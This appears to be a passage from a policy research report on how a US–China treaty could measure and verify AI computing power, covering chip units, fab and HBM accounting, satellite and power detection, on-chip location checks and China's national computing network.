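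If a treaty limited both TPP and bandwidth, the two sides would dispute the ratio between the limits. If the treaty copied the B300's ratio, China would reach the bandwidth limit with 2,000 Ascends for every 1,000 American B300s and have only 30% of the American TPP. If it copied the Ascend's ratio, the United States would reach the TPP limit with about 300 B300s for every 2,000 Chinese Ascends and have only 30% of the Chinese bandwidth. A ratio between the two would leave each side with some allowance that its current chips could not use, so both would have a reason to redesign them.

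Measured throughput would reflect the effects of memory, links between chips, and software in one number. But under a cap, a low score helps the owner, so each side would have reason to run the test badly. Inspectors would need access to both Nvidia's and Huawei's software. Scores would also rise as engineers improved the software, so a country could exceed its limit without installing any new chips.

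Power is the easiest quantity to observe from outside, at sites large enough for satellites to find, and measuring it does not depend on any chip's datasheet. But a power cap allows more compute with every generation of chips. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips perform 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. The United States would gain the most, since TSMC's newer processes use less energy per operation than SMIC's. A state could also hide AI chips among ordinary servers or power them from its own generators. Power therefore works better as a threshold for requiring states to declare a site than as a measure of the compute inside it.

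For a national stock, limiting both TPP and bandwidth seems the best choice. Both are published specifications that inspectors can test on a single chip, and limiting them together removes the easiest ways to gain from a redesign. A limit on training runs would still need to use total FLOP, with a rule for counting low-precision work.

### Changing the unit later

Any unit that a treaty adopts will become outdated. Governments that were mostly allies, and had little at stake in how different chips were counted against each other, took seven years from the first proposals to replace CTP. Washington and Beijing would calculate who gained from each proposed revision.

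The treaty would be easier to revise if each side declared its chips by model and number, and an annex gave the factor for converting each model into the common unit. If the governments later changed a factor, inspectors could recalculate the totals without another count. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, used a fixed factor of this kind when it counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry many more. Both sides accepted the inaccuracy because the rule was simple to apply.

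The treaty could count every new chip model at its peak TPP and bandwidth until both sides agreed on a factor for it. Without such a default, either government could block a rival's new model by refusing to agree on its factor, or install its own new model uncounted during the talks. A new factor could apply only to chips installed after the change, or take effect after a transition period, so that a recalculation didn't put either side over the limit overnight. Regular reviews, like the Wassenaar meetings, would give both sides a set date for raising complaints. But both governments would still have to agree to any change in a bilateral treaty, and whichever side gained from the outdated unit could refuse.

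## Could inspectors count Chinese chips by monitoring fabs and memory plants?

If Beijing let inspectors into its plants, they could probably count newly made Chinese chips to within a few per cent. Estimates made from outside are far less accurate. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations used 800,000 Huawei chips as a "very aggressive" assumption for 2025 and called it double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI later adopted the same number as its ordinary estimate for that year. Chips that left the factories before inspections began would be harder to count, because a visit to a plant does not show where they went.

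### Following a wafer to a data centre

Upstream verification would start with each government declaring every fab that can make advanced logic dies, every plant that makes or stacks HBM, and every firm that packages the two together. Other governments would then look for any that were left out. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests watching for the construction of new fabs, and using satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a closed fab stays closed. Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build secretly, and expect this to remain true for some years.

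At each fab, inspectors would count the blank wafers that enter the line, known as wafer starts. The total would include wafers for phone processors, which SMIC also makes on its advanced lines. The two kinds of chip are easy to tell apart by size. Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip measures 137 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, while each logic die in an Ascend 950 measures about 400. Inspectors could sort the finished wafers by design and count only those that carry AI chips.

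The fab then tests every die. Inspectors would have to count the failures as well as the good dies, since a fab could hide working dies by reporting them as failures. They would have to count HBM stacks at memory plants the same way. At the packaging plant, they could compare both counts with the number of packages assembled. An Ascend 950DT uses two logic dies and four HBM stacks, so the number of packages should be half the number of dies and a quarter of the number of stacks. Inspectors would register each finished chip by its serial number and track it to a declared data centre.

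Dies can also go missing between plants. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI training, makes the last holder responsible for any wafer or die that disappears. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, but many more that carry out the later steps. This matters in China, where several large firms compete to package chips. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

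### Material unaccounted for

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a register that follows chips from fabrication to destruction to nuclear material accountancy. In a nuclear plant, inspectors work out how much material should be there and compare it with how much they find:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because material sticks to pipes and instruments are imprecise. Inspectors therefore ask whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. A large reprocessing plant may separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% error is 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Accountancy cannot rule out diversion at such a plant, which is one reason the agency also uses cameras and seals.

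Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units. Errors would come from false or mistaken figures for yield, scrap and timing. Epoch AI assumes a five-month lag between wafer and chip. At that lag, plants making 1 million H100-equivalents a year would hold over 400,000 unfinished at any moment, and a one-week mistake about the lag would shift about 19,000 from one year's accounts to the next. Inspectors could correct the timing error by counting the unfinished wafers on a fixed date.

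A treaty on compute would also differ from most nuclear treaties because it would need factory accounts from the two leading powers themselves. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) uses nuclear treaties as a case study for AI, covering non-proliferation, US–Soviet arms limits and test bans. Accountancy is used mainly in non-proliferation, where most of the inspected states have no nuclear weapons. The US–Soviet limits mostly counted finished missiles and launchers.

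### A year's production, worked through

Suppose that the only AI dies SMIC's fabs make are for the Ascend 950DT, and that the year's finished chips total 1 million H100-equivalents. That total is about what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2028 using only Chinese memory, although Huawei will have newer chips by then.

A standard approximation gives the number of dies on a round wafer 300 millimetres across, where S is the area of a die in square millimetres:

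gross dies = π × 150² / S − π × 300 / √(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. For a 400-square-millimetre die, the result is 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143. The table uses the 40% yield that industry insiders gave for SMIC, and Epoch AI's figures for packaging yield and the 950's speed.

| Stage | Assumption | Quantity in the year |
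|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | Enough for the total below | 87,400 |
| Gross dies | 143 per wafer | 12.5 million |
| Good dies | 40% yield | 5.0 million |
| Packages assembled | Two dies each | 2.5 million |
| Finished chips | 80% packaging yield | 2.0 million |
| Compute | 0.5 H100-equivalents per chip | 1.0 million H100-equivalents |
| HBM stacks used | Four per package | 10 million |

The count is very sensitive to yield. If the fab reported 40% but achieved 42%, it would have enough spare dies for another 100,000 finished chips, or 50,000 H100-equivalents. A packaging plant that reported 80% but achieved 84% would produce the same surplus. Inspectors would not need to rely on reported yields if they counted the 7.5 million failed dies and watched their destruction.

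Inspectors can check the count of logic dies against the memory plants' records. Another 100,000 finished 950DTs would need 500,000 more memory stacks, counting those lost in the fifth of packages that fail. If the memory plants recorded only 10 million stacks, the spare logic dies cannot have become 950DTs. To hide chips, a government would have to falsify the fabs' and the memory plants' records by matching amounts, and those records come from different companies.

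Even if inspectors did all this, a 5% error would leave 50,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for each year. Satellites reliably find data centres above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts), but the owner could keep each site below that size by dividing the missing chips among six sites. Working together at 40% of peak speed, the chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 60 days. Inspectors would need accounts accurate to 1% to reduce the gap to 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 5% error that always ran in the same direction would add up to 250,000 H100-equivalents after five years of constant output.

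Chinese inspectors would have more computing power to account for. By the rough projection used earlier, the United States adds about 28 million H100-equivalents in 2026. A 5% error in that count would be 1.4 million, more than Chinese designers make that year, so China could reasonably ask for a much smaller error in the American count. It would also want access to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory, and to memory plants in South Korea.

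Access would be awkward in China too, because it could reveal SMIC's yield. Washington wants that figure more than almost any other, since it shows how well the export controls are working. Inspectors would learn less if they stayed off the production line and counted dies as they left the test floor, as American inspectors once checked missiles at the gate of a Soviet plant. They would then need another way to check that no dies left uncounted.

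### Memory as the place to count

HBM looks like the best single component to count. Few plants make it, Huawei is short of it, and most chips for training large models need it. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with HBM and logic dies, and note that large amounts of HBM help distinguish an AI chip from a phone processor.

CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, makes HBM on the same kind of wafer lines as ordinary DRAM, so counting wafers is a poor way to measure HBM output. In the worked example, making 10 million good stacks of eight memory dies a year would take about 52,000 wafers a month. This assumes 120-square-millimetre dies and Wang and colleagues' estimates of CXMT's yields, 35% for the dies and 70% for stacking. They expect the company to process about 420,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. If inspectors wrongly classed 5% of those as ordinary memory, they would miss 21,000 HBM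 wafers a month, or 40% of the HBM in the example.

The stacking line is a better place to count. HBM dies need vertical connections through the silicon, and the plant has to thin the dies and bond them on top of one another. Ordinary DRAM needs none of this. Inspectors could count finished stacks without knowing how CXMT divided its wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM, but they would have to watch every place where stacking happens.

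Counting only HBM would miss a large part of Chinese output. Epoch AI estimates that the 950PR, which uses slower memory, accounts for about 43% of the compute Huawei is making in 2026. Counting logic dies would include it, because the 950PR and the 950DT share the same die. Missing the 950PR would matter less for a treaty that limited only training, since Huawei designed it for reading prompts, but a cap on the national stock of computing power would have to include it.

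Inspectors would also miss foreign memory already in China, because it appears in no Chinese plant's books. Suppose Chinese firms had secretly kept 1 million of the 13 million stacks they bought before the controls of December 2024. At eight stacks per chip and an 80% packaging yield, those would support 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 80,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the 5% error in the example. Inspectors could use Samsung's sales records to establish how many stacks it shipped, and Huawei would have to show what it did with them, but nobody has comparable records for smuggled memory.

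The number of plants is also growing. Epoch AI expects CXMT, XMC, JHICC and Swaysure all to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. According to Wang and colleagues, Huawei and CXMT also plan custom HBM that departs from the industry's standards. A treaty that defined HBM by those standards might leave it out. Huawei also sees advantages in bonding memory directly onto the logic die. If it did, there might be no separate stack to count, and inspectors would have to follow the memory dies into the packaging plant.

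For these reasons, counting HBM works better alongside a count of logic dies than as a substitute for it. Each count covers some of the other's gaps, because hidden logic dies are of little use for training without memory, and hidden memory is of no use without logic.

### Where Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to break

In their July 2026 taxonomy, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found more focus on controlling declared sites than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. For each of these tasks, they looked for the amount of compute below which the available methods stop working.

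| Job | Breaking point in the taxonomy | What Chinese production changes |
|---|---|---|
| Control the use of chips at monitored sites | None, though costs rise as smaller sites come under the rule | Inspectors need methods that work on Chinese chips |
| Bring every new chip into a monitored site | None for tracking; secret fabs become feasible if very few chips are enough | Beijing decides whether inspectors can enter the plants or stop them |
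| Find hidden chips | About 10,000 H100-equivalents, or more if the owner conceals the site | The starting stock is more uncertain |

The judgement that inspectors can track every new chip depends on HBM production being concentrated in three firms and advanced logic production at TSMC. Worldwide, production is still about that concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts 92% of leading-edge logic production in Taiwan and gives HBM a concentration index of 4,174. The index sums the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and three equal firms score 3,333. The largest HBM firm has about 57%. Shares of 57%, 22% and 21% would produce exactly this score and add up to 100%, leaving nothing for a Chinese producer.

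That omission made little difference in 2025, when CXMT had about 1% of the world's HBM wafer capacity, but Wang and colleagues expect its share to reach 12% in 2028. The premise is already wrong for China's own chips, since SMIC makes much of their logic.

Inspectors could still count chips by monitoring China's production of advanced logic and HBM, which come from a handful of companies with large, known sites. But halting production would no longer work as a fallback, because only Beijing could do that in China. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which becomes the main question when there are two separate supply chains.

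### What satellites and power meters can see

The 10-megawatt limit comes from cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with many towers looks odd from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and the cooling for 100 looks like that of any shop or office.

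The evidence for the exact limit is thin because it comes from one test of a classifier, a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten say that intelligence agencies may do better, but that inspectors cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if owners try to conceal them. The 50,000 missing from the worked example fall in the middle of that range.

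Whether this is good enough depends on the treaty's threshold. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 300 days to reach 10²⁶ operations at 40% of peak speed, and would have to stay secret throughout. It would reach 10²⁴, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in three days. Several small sites could also share a training run if methods for training across distant data centres improve. Scher and Thiergart give this as one reason to track chips instead of searching for buildings.

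Less efficient chips should make Chinese sites somewhat easier to detect. If an Ascend 950DT drew as much power as an H100, a 10-megawatt site would hold only 5,000 H100-equivalents, and the 50,000 missing ones would need 100 megawatts instead of 50. This advantage would disappear under a cap on memory bandwidth, because the 950DT has about the same bandwidth as an H100. It would also shrink as Huawei's chips improved.

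Electricity records can also reveal large sites, but smelters, chip fabs and cryptocurrency mines draw steady, round-the-clock power just as data centres do. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to look inside places with unusual demand, including aluminium smelters. Satellites can observe sites without anyone's permission, but getting power records requires help from the local utility, which in China is state-owned.

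Power use is more informative once inspectors know where a site is. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute and exchange results in step, so their power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a passive meter outside the chips can detect this kind of training even when the owner has declared that the site runs only finished models. The best evasion the researchers found escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had expected that it would be difficult to classify work from power use if a determined state tried to hide it. The new result is encouraging, and the meter may suit Chinese hardware because it needs nothing from the chip's maker. However, it detects only training in which chips work in step, and only at sites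 inspectors already know about.

### The chips already installed

Inspectors who started tomorrow would not know how many chips China already had. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the estimate for smuggled chips alone ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That 1.3 million difference is 26 times the yearly gap in the worked example. Full access to SMIC and CXMT would not narrow the range, because most of the smuggled chips came from neither company.

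Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census based on chipmakers' records and any government registers. They would set a low threshold for registration, because a register costs little and allows stricter oversight to be added later. They expect that chips left unaccounted for could shrink to a marginal source of computing power, comparable to others such as consumer chips. Nvidia's and Huawei's records might make this possible for chips sold openly, but smuggled chips disappear from the records once they are diverted.

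A material balance, which subtracts the stock on hand from receipts, can still show where some chips went missing, but not where they are now. For example, according to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, suggests that its Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported from Nvidia.

Scher and colleagues have the most detailed plan for existing chips. Governments would require owners to report their clusters, compare the reports with sales records, interview technicians, pay people to hand in chips and monitor the repair trade. An accompanying timetable allows more time than the draft treaty's 120-day deadline. Clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents would be registered by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year.

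The plan relies heavily on each government's willingness to search its own territory. Foreign inspectors would see samples of the sales data and might make spot checks. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret state project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels. This argument is more convincing for Nvidia chips, whose maker keeps its books outside China, than for Huawei's Ascend chips. If a state laboratory got Ascends directly from the factory in 2025, the transfer would appear only in records that Beijing controls.

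If inspectors counted new chips accurately, the hidden stock would shrink as old chips were retired. At the earlier projection's retirement rate of a tenth per year, 1.6 million hidden H100-equivalents would fall to about 940,000 after five years, and sooner if heavily used chips fail faster. Repairs and spare parts could slow the decline, so inspectors would have to monitor that trade too. Meanwhile, they could not rule out a hidden stock large enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations, however good their access to the fabs.

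## Can chip tracking and on-chip verification work on Chinese hardware?

Even if inspectors counted every new die, they would still need to know where the finished chips went and what they were computing. Chips can report some of this using software like Nvidia's, and Huawei could build something similar into its Ascend chips. But American inspectors would then be relying on a chip that Huawei designed, and no US law can make Huawei change the design. Equipment that inspectors attach from outside avoids much of this problem, but it requires access to the site, and most of it is still unproven.

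### How a chip can report on itself

Most of these methods rely on a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer stores in the chip. The chip signs messages with its key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which chip signed them. A signed message about the chip's own state, such as its firmware version, is called an attestation. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security issue for location checks.

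A location check combines the signature with a clock. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A chip that replies to a server within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 kilometres away, because light would take over 12 milliseconds to get there and back. Fibre and network equipment slow the signal, so a chip can look further away than it is, but a fast reply still rules out a distant location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100s. *Location Verification for AI Chips*,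 from the Washington think tank IAPS, says a software-only scheme would probably cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

This precision is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but a treaty would require confirming that chips are at their declared sites. If a server next to Huawei's data centre at Horinger received a chip's reply within 1 millisecond, the chip could not be in Beijing but could still be in the nearby city of Hohhot. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm that they are still together. Inspectors would not learn where the machines were, which the Chinese government might find easier to accept, but one visit could establish their initial location.

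A chip could produce signed workload records that include a count of its operations and a digital fingerprint of the code it ran. Under Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring training, chips would occasionally save snapshots of a model's internal numbers so that inspectors could later check the developer's account of how it trained the model. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the underlying file, but if the developer later substitutes a different file, the fingerprints won't match.

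An expiring licence, signed by a regulator, lets a chip run for a set period or number of operations. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it gets a new one. A licence for 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about a month at 40% of peak speed. The regulator could tell from the licences which owners were using a lot of compute, but not whether a thousand licences had gone into one training run or many small jobs.

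Limiting the links between chips would mainly restrict training. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow external ones. Such a group could still answer users, because text takes up little space. If each chip wrote 9,228 tokens a second, the best rate in the Nvidia tests cited earlier, and each token took 4 bytes, the group would send out about 5 megabytes a second. To train a model the size of Llama 3 405B across several groups, the chips would have to keep exchanging updates of about 810 gigabytes. One exchange at 5 megabytes a second would take about two days, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

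Whether this is enough depends on the treaty's threshold. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need over 60 years to reach 10²⁶ operations at 40% of peak speed, but only about 230 days to reach 10²⁴, the limit in the MIRI draft. Advances in training across distant sites would also weaken the method. The group size would be contentious because 128 Ascend 950DTs have less than a quarter of the 8-bit speed of 128 B300s. Beijing would probably want to limit each group's computing power instead of its number of chips.

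*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposed a more general device called the flexHEG. A small guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip and apply whatever rules the parties had agreed, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. The rules could limit total operations, restrict the size of a dataset or require a licence, and the parties could change them without replacing the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers versions that chipmakers would build in and others that would be added to existing chips. In one design, the interlock, data going into and out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) called these modules conceptual and recommended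 pursuing simpler measures, such as offline licensing, in the meantime.

### What Nvidia offers in late 2026

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a chip-tracking system in commercial use. Data centre operators install a small program on each server that sends power, temperature and fault readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the program cannot change the server's configuration, and has published its source code. Chips in Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, also sign measurements of their firmware, which Nvidia checks against the expected values daily or on demand. The service monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H20 that Nvidia sold to China and the H100, but without the signed checks.

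Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use it to show US auditors which chips they had and where. The company also promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain how it would verify locations in an audit. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses communication delays to check location, but Nvidia's technical description mentions no such check.

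Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 GPUs. Even if they were all B300s, they would equal about 230,000 H100s, or about 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The tool does not report which model a chip is training or stop the training, and a treaty on training runs would need both functions.

Scher and Thiergart see Nvidia's trusted execution environments as another starting point. These are protected areas in which a chip runs only approved code and keeps the data hidden. Two governments could use them to test a model without seeing each other's secrets. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a government with large resources.

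### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The US Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By early December, leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill had not yet passed.

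Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the act from June, sets a modest requirement. It gives the Commerce Department a year to write a rule for exported AI chips, and the department can accept on-site audits, statements from trustworthy companies or timed pings to a landmark server. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The final text may differ, although Eastland's sources said the attached bills had changed little.

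The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before it could operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

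A more serious objection is that any compulsory function gives attackers a new target. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities. Only one commercial phone included it. The comparison is harsh on a rule that audits could satisfy, but it fits Foster's licensing plan better, because whoever controlled the licences could stop the chips from working.

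The act's larger gap as a basis for mutual limits is that it does not apply to chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is, so Chinese inspectors would have almost nothing to check. Domestic production in China could also undermine the act, because the Commerce Department may waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too heavily and enough foreign chips not subject to them are on the market. Huawei is the obvious source of such chips.

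### Who holds the key

The US government can regulate Nvidia's products because Nvidia is an American company. It claims that its export rules also cover Huawei's Ascend chips because American technology helps to make them, but it cannot order Huawei to add a signing key or SMIC to manufacture a new circuit, whereas the Chinese government could.

In Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, signed checks go to an Nvidia service, which compares them with values that Nvidia supplied. If Huawei launched a version that worked the same way, American inspectors would have to rely on Huawei, the company being inspected, to tell them whether its chips were in order. Chinese inspectors have the same problem with Nvidia's checks on American data centres.

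The United States also has to worry that an Ascend chip's reports leave something out, while China worries that American chips contain hidden functions that could spy on their owners or shut the chips down. Beijing summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors of this kind in the H20. A treaty could partly address China's concern by limiting the verification functions on each country's chips to reporting, with no way to disable the chips remotely, but this would not assure Washington that the reports were complete.

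### Building trust in a rival's chip

Joint design is the most direct solution, and it has a nuclear precedent. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. They settled much of the technical approach, but the governments never used it for inspections. Joint work on AI chips would face an extra obstacle because, since October 2022, US rules have required Americans to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China.

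Open specifications require less of each side. If Huawei published the design of the reporting function, American engineers could look for flaws without visiting a laboratory in Shenzhen. Huawei has set some precedent for openness. Its executive Xu said in 2025 that the company would release the specifications of UnifiedBus, the network that connects its chips. But a published design does not prove that the chip in a server matches it.

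Random sampling addresses that gap. Inspectors would pick chips at the packaging plant, take them apart and compare them with the agreed design. If a fraction p of all chips differs from the design, a random sample of n chips contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips were different, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% were different, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 for the same probability. In the earlier example of 2 million Ascend 950DTs a year, 0.1% is 2,000 chips, or 1,000 H100-equivalents. The 3,000 sampled chips would cost about $60 million at Epoch AI's assumed price, which the treaty's members could afford. The weak point is the examination, because inspectors cannot check all of the roughly 90 billion transistors on an Ascend, and sampling would not help them find a flaw that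 all the chips share.

A third-party security module would make the examination much easier. This small, separate chip would do no AI work, so a factory could make it on an old process with features large enough for inspectors to photograph. A neutral country could supply the module, or each side could supply one and the AI chip would have to satisfy both. The module still needs accurate information about what the AI chip is doing, so the interlock puts it in the path of the data. Huawei would therefore have to cooperate on the connection, but Washington would need to trust only the module and its wiring, not the whole Ascend.

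### Equipment outside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chip, two use devices outside it, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The approach is well suited to a treaty with China because five of the six layers would still work even if the United States trusted nothing inside an Ascend chip.

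Passive power meters are one example, and the test described in the previous section showed that they can detect large training runs in which chips work in step. Network taps, which monitor traffic on the cables between machines, are easier to use on Nvidia's systems than on Huawei's. Working with 16-bit numbers, a 72-chip rack of Nvidia B300s would need about five years to reach 10²⁵ operations, so any run of that size has to send data between racks, where a tap would detect it. A single Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD could reach 10²⁵ in about ten weeks at the same precision, or five weeks with 8-bit numbers, without sending much data outside its own network. Inspectors would have to put taps between the SuperPoD's 160 cabinets, on links that carry far more traffic.

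A more direct way to check the records is to re-run a random sample of the owner's declared jobs and compare the results. By the same sampling formula, if a tenth of the declared jobs were false, re-running 30 would have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one false job.

Differences in hardware and software make it harder to check a job by repeating it and comparing the results. Chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits, so the same job can give slightly different answers on an Ascend and an Nvidia GPU. A job in Huawei's HiF8 format has no exact equivalent on Nvidia hardware. Inspectors would do best to repeat Ascend jobs on Ascends, with the same version of Huawei's CANN software. They would only need to trust those Ascends to calculate correctly, which they can test on problems whose answers they know.

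Finding a place to repeat a computing job is harder. The work requires the developer's code, data and perhaps its trained model, so it would have to happen in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

The results of these checks would feed into compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the work they have verified and ask whether the remaining chip time would be enough to hide a violation. A site with 16,000 Ascend 950DTs, equal to 8,000 H100s, could perform about 10²⁶ operations in a year at 40% of peak speed. If inspectors verified 95% of that, about 5 × 10²⁴ would remain unverified. That is too little for a run at the 10²⁶ threshold, but five times the limit in the MIRI draft. Inspectors would have to verify 99% to enforce the MIRI limit at this one site.

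### Chips already in service

Tracking or verification functions built into new chips would not cover older ones. Even if every chip added from January 2028 had a mechanism that both sides trusted, chips from before 2028 would still provide about 35% of China's compute at the end of 2030 in the earlier projection's low case and 13% in its high case.

About half of the compute in China at the end of 2025 came from imported chips, either legal or smuggled. American inspectors would find Nvidia's cryptographic keys easier to trust than Huawei's. However, the owner of a smuggled chip has little reason to connect it to an Nvidia service, and Beijing would be reluctant to let an American company monitor its data centres.

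| Method | Nvidia chips in service | Ascends in service | Open problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Shown on H100s | Needs a signed identity from Huawei | Reliability across a national stock |
| Signed workload records | Partial basis in Nvidia's security features | Needs Huawei's keys and firmware | Security against a state that owns the chips |
| FlexHEG added later | Possible in principle | Possible in principle, with Huawei's help | A working device on a large cluster |
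| Power meters | Usable with site access | Usable with site access | Training in which chips do not work in step |
| Network taps | Needed between racks | Needed inside each SuperPoD | Coverage of very fast links |
| Re-running declared work | Needs Nvidia machines | Needs Ascends and CANN | A data centre that both sides trust |

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one form of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, the methods closest to use are still delay checks, signed firmware reports and inspections. Only inspections would work on Ascend chips without Huawei's help, and they would also need Beijing's permission. No test has shown that a device attached to a cluster can withstand months of attack by a government that owns the building.

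The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would therefore start by giving inspectors continuous physical access, with tamper-resistant chip functions developed later. They argue that finer control over individual chips would allow more AI work to go ahead with fewer inspections. This gives Beijing its own reason to help design these functions for Ascend chips, since the alternative would be foreign inspectors stationed permanently in Chinese data centres.

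## Could China's national computing power network supply declarations and oversight?

Inspectors would need a list of data centres before they could meter one or re-run its computations. The Chinese government already keeps several such lists because it is joining the country's data centres into a national computing power network, through which a company in Shanghai could rent chips in Inner Mongolia. These lists contain much of the information a treaty declaration would need. They cover the chips that internet companies keep for their own use least well, and the published rules do not mention military sites.

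### From eight hubs to 31 provinces

The network grew out of a 2021 plan for data-centre hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, in which the government tried to stop provinces from all rushing to build at once. In early 2022 it approved eight hubs and ten clusters within them, according to China Telecom's cloud business, 天翼云 (2022). Four hubs serve the regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu, and the other four are Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Officials call the project "East Data, West Computing". The western hubs' main attraction is cheap power. Electricity for computing centres costs about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, less than half the price around Beijing and Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*.

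In December 2023 five government bodies issued guidance on linking the hubs into one network. They wanted the hubs to receive over 60% of new computing power by the end of 2025, according to the state media report *China accelerates building of national computing power network*.

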